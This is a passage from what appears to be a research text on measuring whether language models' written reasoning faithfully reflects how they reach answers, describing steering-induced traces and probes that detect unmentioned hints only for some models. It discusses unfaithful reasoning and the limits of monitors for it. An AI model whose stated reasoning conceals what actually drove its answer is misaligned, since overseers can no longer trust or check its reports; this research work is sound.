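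Finally, the signal has to respond to the change. Experimenters can use steering to produce traces whose answers they know came from the added direction and not from the written argument. A measure of faithfulness should flag these traces, but such artificial cases may differ from natural ones. Angdembay and colleagues trained probes on traces that models had written after being told to choose an answer first, and these probes could not detect the traces that people had labeled unfaithful. Probes trained on traces in which a hint had changed the answer without being mentioned in the text could detect them, but only for some models and sources of hints.
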